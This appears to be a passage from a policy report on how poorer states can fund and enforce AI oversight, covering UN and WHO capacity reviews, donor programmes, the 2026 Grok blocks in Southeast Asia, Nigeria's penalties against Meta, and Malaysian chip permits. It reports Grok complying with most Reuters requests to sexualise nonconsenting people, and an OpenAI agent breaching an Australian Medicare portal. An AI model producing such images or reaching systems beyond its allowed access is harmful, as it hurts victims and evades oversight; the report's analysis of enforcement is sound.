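The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution requires every country to pass and enforce suitable laws, and the Council asked each for a first report within six months. Twelve years later, 17 of the 193 UN members had not sent one. As with nuclear safeguards, many of these were small or poor states with little relevant industry.

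A committee of the Security Council, with a small group of experts, records each country's measures in a table. The committee stresses that this table does not measure compliance. It can show that a country has a law on exporting dangerous chemicals, but not whether a customs officer would recognise a suspicious shipment. The committee also passes requests for help to possible donors, but it has no large fund of its own, so a government that knows what it lacks may still have to wait for a donor.

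In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation to measure countries' actual performance more closely. Foreign experts spend about a week with national officials, and together they score the country from 1 to 5 on abilities such as laboratory testing, disease surveillance and emergency response. The evaluations are voluntary, and most countries publish them. They are more demanding than a checklist of laws because the experts can question officials and visit laboratories.

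In a 2020 study in *Epidemiology & Infection*, Haider and colleagues found that countries with higher scores neither detected Covid-19 faster nor had lower death rates from it. A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022, covering 177 countries, also found no meaningful link between several preparedness measures, including these scores, and infection or fatality rates. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another. The evaluations had not measured trust, or whether leaders would act on their own experts' advice.

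The scores may be better than these results imply. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations and count deaths more completely, which makes their death rates look worse. After correcting for these differences, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking of preparedness, had fewer excess deaths. This shows how much the link between preparedness scores and deaths depends on how countries are compared, but it doesn't validate the WHO scores.

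For an AI authority, a drill would be more informative than a score. A partner institute could send a mock warning late on a Friday that a model used in local hospitals was giving dangerous drug doses. The authority would record how long the warning took to reach the right official, and how long staff then took to find the hospitals and tell them what to do. Two drills a year would cost little and would quickly reveal an unread inbox or a missing legal power.

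### AI programmes so far

Governments have promised a lot of help with AI, but most of it is for using the technology. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries. The General Assembly had created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue is a forum where every UN member can raise its needs, but it has no fund for national regulators.

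| Offer | What its sponsors announced | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund on AI (UN proposal) | Target of $3 billion | Skills, data and affordable computing |
| United Arab Emirates, 2025 | $1 billion | AI projects in African countries |
| Britain, Canada and partners, 2023 | £80 million, of which £38 million from Britain | AI research and use in Africa, and help with regulation for at least ten countries |
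| China, 2024 | Ten training workshops by the end of 2025 | Training, mainly for developing countries |

These sums are targets and promises, and the slow funding of Rwanda's AI policy is a reason not to count them until they are paid. Donors can also change their plans. The United States, a partner in the 2023 programme, closed its main aid agency in 2025.

Only the British-led offer set a target for how many countries to help with regulation, and helping a government write an AI law is easier than helping it test a model. China's workshops may teach officials something useful, but counting workshops has the same weakness as counting Norwegian trips. China also drafted a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, which members adopted by consensus in July 2024. The resolution encourages cooperation but doesn't commit any country to a specific amount of money.

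The international network of AI safety institutes comes closest to the method of Tax Inspectors Without Borders. In the network's 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff worked on a real test alongside colleagues from richer countries, but the network did not report how much the Kenyan staff learned. It could find out by having each new member run a small test alone a year later while an experienced institute runs the same test.

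### Paying for work that earns nothing

Tax audits can pay for themselves, so donors to Tax Inspectors Without Borders can cite the revenue raised, and finance ministers have a reason to keep good auditors. An AI tester who prevents a fraud may save citizens a lot of money, but none of it appears in the testing unit's accounts, and some of the benefit may go to people abroad. The unit therefore needs funding that doesn't depend on the violations it finds.

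Fines are a poor source of funding, because the income disappears if companies comply, and a unit that depends on fines has a reason to look for trivial breaches. Host states can charge data centres a registration fee. A market state has no such sites, but it could charge the licensed businesses that use AI in risky services. If 400 banks, insurers and clinics each paid $200 a year, they would cover the $80,000 estimated earlier for a share in joint tests. Very small economies may not have 400 such firms, and would then need money from the general budget or from other states.

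Donors could reduce the risk of a sudden stop by withdrawing gradually. For a unit that costs $80,000 a year, a donor might pay the full cost in the first year, then 75, 50 and 25 percent in the next three. Over the four years, the donor would pay $200,000 and the government $120,000. A government that refused to promise its share would show early that it did not value the work enough to continue it. The members of an AI treaty could permanently fund units in very poor countries through compulsory dues, as IAEA members do for inspections.

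Donors can also influence the work they fund. Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, studied three early tax programmes, in which Britain worked with Rwanda, the Netherlands with Ghana and France with Senegal. According to the Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *Eurodad's perspective on Tax Inspectors Without Borders*, *The Guardian* reported Eurodad's claim that serious conflicts of interest had undermined the initiative. A conflict could arise, for example, when a foreign auditor sees the files of a company from the auditor's own country. An American or Chinese expert who helps a small state test a model from the expert's own country would be in the same position.

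Providers can also skew a programme without bad intent. Fugelsnes and colleagues traced many of the Norwegian programme's weaknesses to the premise that regular Norwegian tax staff would provide the help. More than a hundred of them took part, most only occasionally, and some taught general subjects, such as computer networks and call-centre manners, that local firms could probably have taught more cheaply. Norway's parliament had mandated the programme, so the aid agency could not easily threaten to withdraw its funding. An AI company that offers free training may likewise teach officials to use its own product when they need to learn how to test such products.

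Rwanda's tax authority limited this problem by writing its own strategy and having one office decide which donor would support each part. A small AI authority could do the same with a two-page list of the languages it wants tested, the local services it worries about most, the software it already uses and the posts it can afford to keep. It could accept help from rival donors for different items and turn down any offer that matched nothing on the list.

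## Cases of states acting against AI and technology companies

Even trained officials with a secure budget have to get companies to obey. No low-capacity state has yet enforced a frontier AI obligation, so the nearest evidence comes from governments that confronted technology companies over sexual images, personal data, taxes and chip exports. These governments had the most success when anyone could see the problem and the remedy required little of the company.

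### Three countries block Grok

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photos of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse appeared on X. Because the images were public, governments could learn about them from victims, journalists and officials who saw them on X.

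Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding safeguards (TechNode Global, 2026). The regulator considered the replies insufficient because they relied on users to report bad images, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials found no effective safeguards to stop people from using Grok to make pornography out of photos of Indonesian residents. An ordinary user account and the company's own letters gave both governments enough evidence.

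Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. Philippine telecoms officials carried out the block within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). In *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, Trajano (2026) argues that the three governments could act quickly because they had already blocked pornography and gambling sites. They had the legal powers and technical procedures, and didn't need an AI law or an AI specialist.

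The blocks were probably incomplete. Malaysia's communications minister said the restriction applied only to Grok, not to all of X, according to the national news agency, Bernama (2026). Internet providers can block Grok's own website but cannot easily pick out requests to Grok inside X, because the traffic is encrypted. A full block would therefore need X's cooperation or a block on X itself. People can also get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. None of the three governments appears to have measured how many people could still reach Grok.

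### What X promised and who checked

| | Access blocked | Access restored | Reason given for restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | X's written commitment, under continued supervision |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | X's confirmation that it had added safeguards |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | xAI's pledge, and officials' own check of the safeguards |

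Indonesia set the most careful terms for restoring access to Grok. An official called X's commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The ministry also threatened another suspension if it found violations, according to SpaceDaily's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Malaysia restored access after X confirmed the new measures, according to The Vibes (2026), but the regulator did not say what they were.

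A Philippine official said his agency had checked Grok's safeguards and was satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). He did not say how many requests the agency had tried or how many Grok had refused. The block lasted five days, and the two sides still had to meet to settle the terms when the agency announced that it would lift the block.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by giving it clothed photos of themselves and one another and asking it to put the people in sexual or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With samples this small, the fall from 82 to 67 percent could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly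 the same requests, so safeguards were feasible.

The reporters were in the United States and Britain, and X had promised stricter limits in places where such images are illegal, so Grok may have been more restricted in Jakarta or Manila. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity. But other evidence is consistent with their results. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported a think tank's finding that most of the user-generated Grok content it analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

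Any of the three governments could have repeated the Reuters test from a local account before lifting its block. The test would have taken an afternoon and required photos of a few consenting adults. If Grok had refused 50 requests in a row, its true failure rate would probably have been no higher than about 6 percent. If it had complied with 40 of the 50, the government would have had a reason to keep the block and a failure rate to publish.

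### How much the larger markets mattered

X announced its main restrictions on Grok on 14 January, after a global backlash (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had opened a formal investigation that could lead to a fine of 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue (Ofcom, 2026). India had reported that X had removed thousands of posts, and California had begun its own inquiry, according to a news report on LexisNexis. The Philippines blocked Grok two days after X's announcement, so that block cannot have caused the restrictions.

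Nobody outside the company can tell how much each government contributed to X's changes. Governments of larger markets could threaten much greater losses, so X would probably have changed something even without the two Asian blocks. The three Asian governments did get the company's attention. Malaysia's minister had dismissed X's first answers as pro forma, but the regulator met with the company within two weeks of the block. Indonesia got a written commitment, and xAI told the Philippines it would modify Grok for the local market.

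Britain and the EU have moved far more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October 2026, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January and had not decided it by early December, according to Vergnolle. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people, with fines of up to €35 million, took effect on 2 December (Stanciuc 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will help more than vigorous enforcement of the existing ones.

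The slower investigations can uncover more. Ofcom used its power to demand information and found that, under certain conditions, accounts without proof of age could see pornography that X had meant to hide from them. This fault had little to do with the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation, and X fixed it at once. An authority that can only block services would probably have missed it.

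### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

According to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) began investigating a new privacy policy for Meta's WhatsApp in May 2021. Although the policy was public, the FCCPC and the country's data protection commission needed 38 months to establish whether Meta's conduct was lawful. They concluded that Meta had discriminated against and exploited Nigerian consumers. The FCCPC rejected the remedies Meta proposed in April 2024, and in July it imposed a $220 million penalty.

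A tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025 and gave Meta 60 days to pay it, along with $35,000 to the FCCPC (Onyekachi, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*, 2025). Meta appealed and warned that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, according to Dawn's *Facebook could be shut in Nigeria, Meta warns*. Officials called the warning a pressure campaign (Semafor, *Nigeria accuses Meta of pressure campaign over threat to cut off apps*, 2025). The services stayed available, but Meta apparently had not paid by September 2026, more than a year after the deadline. No payment had been reported by then, and Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that Meta was still negotiating a settlement.

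Two other Nigerian authorities also penalised Meta, and a court ruled against it in a private lawsuit.

| Who acted | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection commission | $220 million | Tribunal upheld it; Meta still negotiating in September 2026 |
| Data protection commission | $32.8 million | Commission gave it up in a settlement in October 2025 |
| Advertising regulator | 60 billion naira | Federal court struck it down in June 2026 |
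| Lagos court, private lawsuit | $100,000 | Judge ordered it in September 2026, with eight weeks to comply |

After a 17-month investigation, Nigeria's data protection commission ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million, get Nigerians' express consent before using their data to target advertisements, and stop sending data abroad without approval. Meta sued. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times later obtained the settlement, which the commission had not published. Its investigation, republished by allAfrica as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and paid only the commission's legal fees. The settlement replaced the detailed orders with a promise that Meta would use its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection, and referred to duties that Nigerian law already imposed.

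The commission defends the deal as a way to correct a company's conduct without relying on fines, and its spokesman says Meta is complying. Outsiders cannot confirm that Meta is complying. Tracy Keshi of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development told Premium Times that there were no independent audits or official disclosures about Meta's advertising. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, said Meta's privacy features in Nigeria are part of a global system shaped by stricter rules in places such as Europe. If he is right, Nigerians would have received some of the improvements even without a Nigerian case.

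In June 2026 Nigeria's data protection commission launched a two-year programme, supported by Meta, to raise awareness of privacy and strengthen the country's institutions, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). The programme may do some good, but the commission could now put it at risk by acting against Meta again.

Nigeria's advertising regulator, ARCON, lost to Meta in court on legal rather than technical grounds. The judge found that it had exceeded its legal powers and denied Meta a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. A new AI authority could make the same mistakes even with excellent test results. A few weeks of a good lawyer's time before it issues an order may help it more than another engineer would.

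The private lawsuit was smaller but more precise. The judge held that Meta could not rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for profiling them for advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The data protection commission had given up a similar point on consent a year earlier. Private lawsuits can therefore supplement a weak regulator if the courts are independent and someone can pay for the case.

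### Taxes that Meta agreed to collect

Meta has been much more cooperative about VAT. When a Nigerian shop buys advertising from a company in Ireland or California, the seller may have no Nigerian office for tax officials to visit. Officials know such sales take place because they can see the advertisements and the shop pays by bank transfer or card. But they would struggle to collect a small tax from each of thousands of buyers.

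African governments increasingly require foreign sellers to collect value-added tax (VAT). South Africa began in June 2014 and Nigeria in January 2022, when Facebook started adding the 7.5 percent tax to Nigerian advertisers' bills. The method depends on simplified registration, which the OECD, the World Bank and the African Tax Administration Forum recommend in their *VAT Digital Toolkit for Africa* (2023). A foreign company registers online, files a short return and pays from abroad, without opening an office. Nigeria exempts suppliers with less than $25,000 a year in Nigerian sales from this requirement.

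The revenue figures are less clear than governments suggest, and Nigeria's do not show how much the simplified system added. Its National Bureau of Statistics reports "foreign VAT" separately from the VAT on imported goods. Foreign VAT rose from 171.7 billion naira in the first quarter of 2021, before the new system, to 435.7 billion in the first quarter of 2024, but its share of all VAT fell from 35 to 30 percent. The naira also lost roughly two-thirds of its value against the dollar between the two quarters, so a payment that stayed the same in dollars would have roughly tripled in naira. The category also covers more than digital services.

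Unlike the fines, charging VAT costs Meta little, because customers bear most of the tax and the company already charges it in dozens of countries. Meta doesn't have to change its product or admit to breaking the law. In the earlier deterrence formula, the cost of complying is so low that even a weak threat is enough. A market state could ask AI developers for something equally easy, such as an online registration that names the models they offer, a contact person and the languages they have tested.

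Tax officials can also check a company's return against bank and card records, as officials in Ecuador did. No similar records exist for checking a developer's statement about its safety tests, so an AI register would help officials find the right person to call but do little to help them find out whether the company told the truth.

### Malaysia's permits for AI chips

Malaysia, a host state, learned largely from abroad that Nvidia chips might be passing through it to China. In March 2025 the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to keep them from reaching China. Singapore had just charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and some of the servers had gone on to Malaysia.

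On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips made in the United States. The trade ministry used a general clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, so it did not need a new law. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. This puts most of the work on exporters, while customs officers mainly have to recognise the chips and ask for the permit.

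Malaysia has published little about how it applies the rule. Figures on permits, refusals and seizures would help, but they would be hard to interpret. If the ministry refused no permits, for example, the exporters might all be honest, or the smugglers might never apply. Inspecting a random sample of outgoing server shipments would give a better idea of compliance.

The rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia while foreigners use them. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives. The drives contained 80 terabytes of data, which the engineers used to train AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. If each server contained eight H100s, the servers could have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four months. Because no chip crossed a border, the rule required no permit.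 A duty on the data centre to report large customers would have covered the rental, and the trade ministry could have learned of it from the data centre instead of the press.

### Australia learns three months late

A capable state can depend just as much on outsiders for information. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

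Australia owned the portal and has far more cybersecurity specialists than most countries, but it learned of the breach only when someone told it. A smaller state with fewer people watching its networks would probably do no better, and might never hear of a breach that a company chose not to disclose.

New York's new law requires developers to report a safety incident to New York within 72 hours. The affected government needs a similar right. It would take a market state almost no effort to pass a law requiring any developer with local users to report breaches of local systems. The law would not detect breaches, but it would make failing to report one for three months an offence, which a court could punish without understanding how the agent worked.

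### Visible harms and hidden duties

Grok's images harmed people who could complain, but a developer can breach most frontier AI obligations without anyone outside the company being hurt or even noticing.

| Breach | Who can notice it | What a weak authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes abusive images | Victims and other users | A complaints office and a test account |
| A privacy policy breaks the law | Users and lawyers | A lawyer who reads it |
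| A published risk report leaves out a product | Readers who know the product | Someone who reads the report closely |
| An agent breaks into a public database | The database's staff, if they keep good logs | Security staff, or a duty to report |
| A developer understates its training compute | Its employees and perhaps the cloud company | Cloud records and the developer's own accounts |
| A developer skips a weapons-risk test | Its employees | Power to inspect internal records, or an insider |

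X's risk reports under EU law belong in the third row. The law requires very large platforms to assess the risks from their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". To show that Grok should have been included, Vergnolle had to study how X and xAI are connected. Vergnolle found three variants of the chatbot, each either part of X's service or closely related to it. The Commission opened its investigation of Grok only after the images had spread.

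The company's staffing was even harder to see. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A government with the power to request this information could have obtained it by sending one letter. Instead, the public learned it from journalists after the damage had occurred.

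Governments' success against Grok is weak evidence that they could enforce a duty to report training compute or test for weapons risks. Indonesia's officials could see that Grok was making the images. If a developer told them its tests had found that a model gave no help with pathogens, they could only believe the developer, ask another government or refuse to use the model.

### The cases nobody hears about

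These cases are a biased sample, because blocking a famous chatbot makes news around the world and an unanswered letter to a company usually does not. Malaysia's notices of 3 and 8 January had drawn only two unsatisfactory replies, so without the power to block, Malaysia would have been one of the less visible cases. Trajano points out that other conservative societies faced similar harms from Grok and took no comparable action. Some may have lacked the means, and others may not have wanted a dispute with Musk or the US government.

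Regulators in several rich countries have failed to enforce fines against Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photos from the internet to build a facial recognition service. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands each fined it between €20 million and €30.5 million. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the 2024 Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority then began to consider whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. The regulators were competent and their findings were clear, but Clearview had no assets within their reach. It also did not sell to the European public, so they had no popular service to block.

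A developer that publishes model weights and earns nothing in a country could be in the same position as Clearview. Nigeria, by contrast, could threaten Meta's advertising business.

### Blocking as censorship

Governments can also use their power to block services such as Grok to silence critics. In June 2021, Nigeria suspended Twitter (now X) two days after the company deleted a post by the president. The suspension lasted seven months, and West Africa's regional court later ruled it unlawful. The government said it had reached a settlement with Twitter, but the terms are still secret, according to Premium Times. In July 2025, six months before Indonesia's block, a Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan.

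Malaysia's case against Grok rested partly on section 233 of its communications law, which covers "grossly offensive" content as well as obscene images. Campaigners have long accused Malaysian governments of using that section against political speech. The sexual images were a strong reason to act, but the section's wording would also allow a block for much weaker reasons.

Britain is stricter. Ofcom must ask a court to block a service, and the court may do so only if a block is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. This protects speech better but takes longer, and it depends on judges being able to rule against the government. Where they can't, a narrow law matters more. It could limit emergency blocks to listed harms such as child abuse images, and require the regulator to publish its evidence and the test the company must pass. It could also make blocks expire after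 30 days, longer than any of the three Grok blocks lasted, unless a court extends them.
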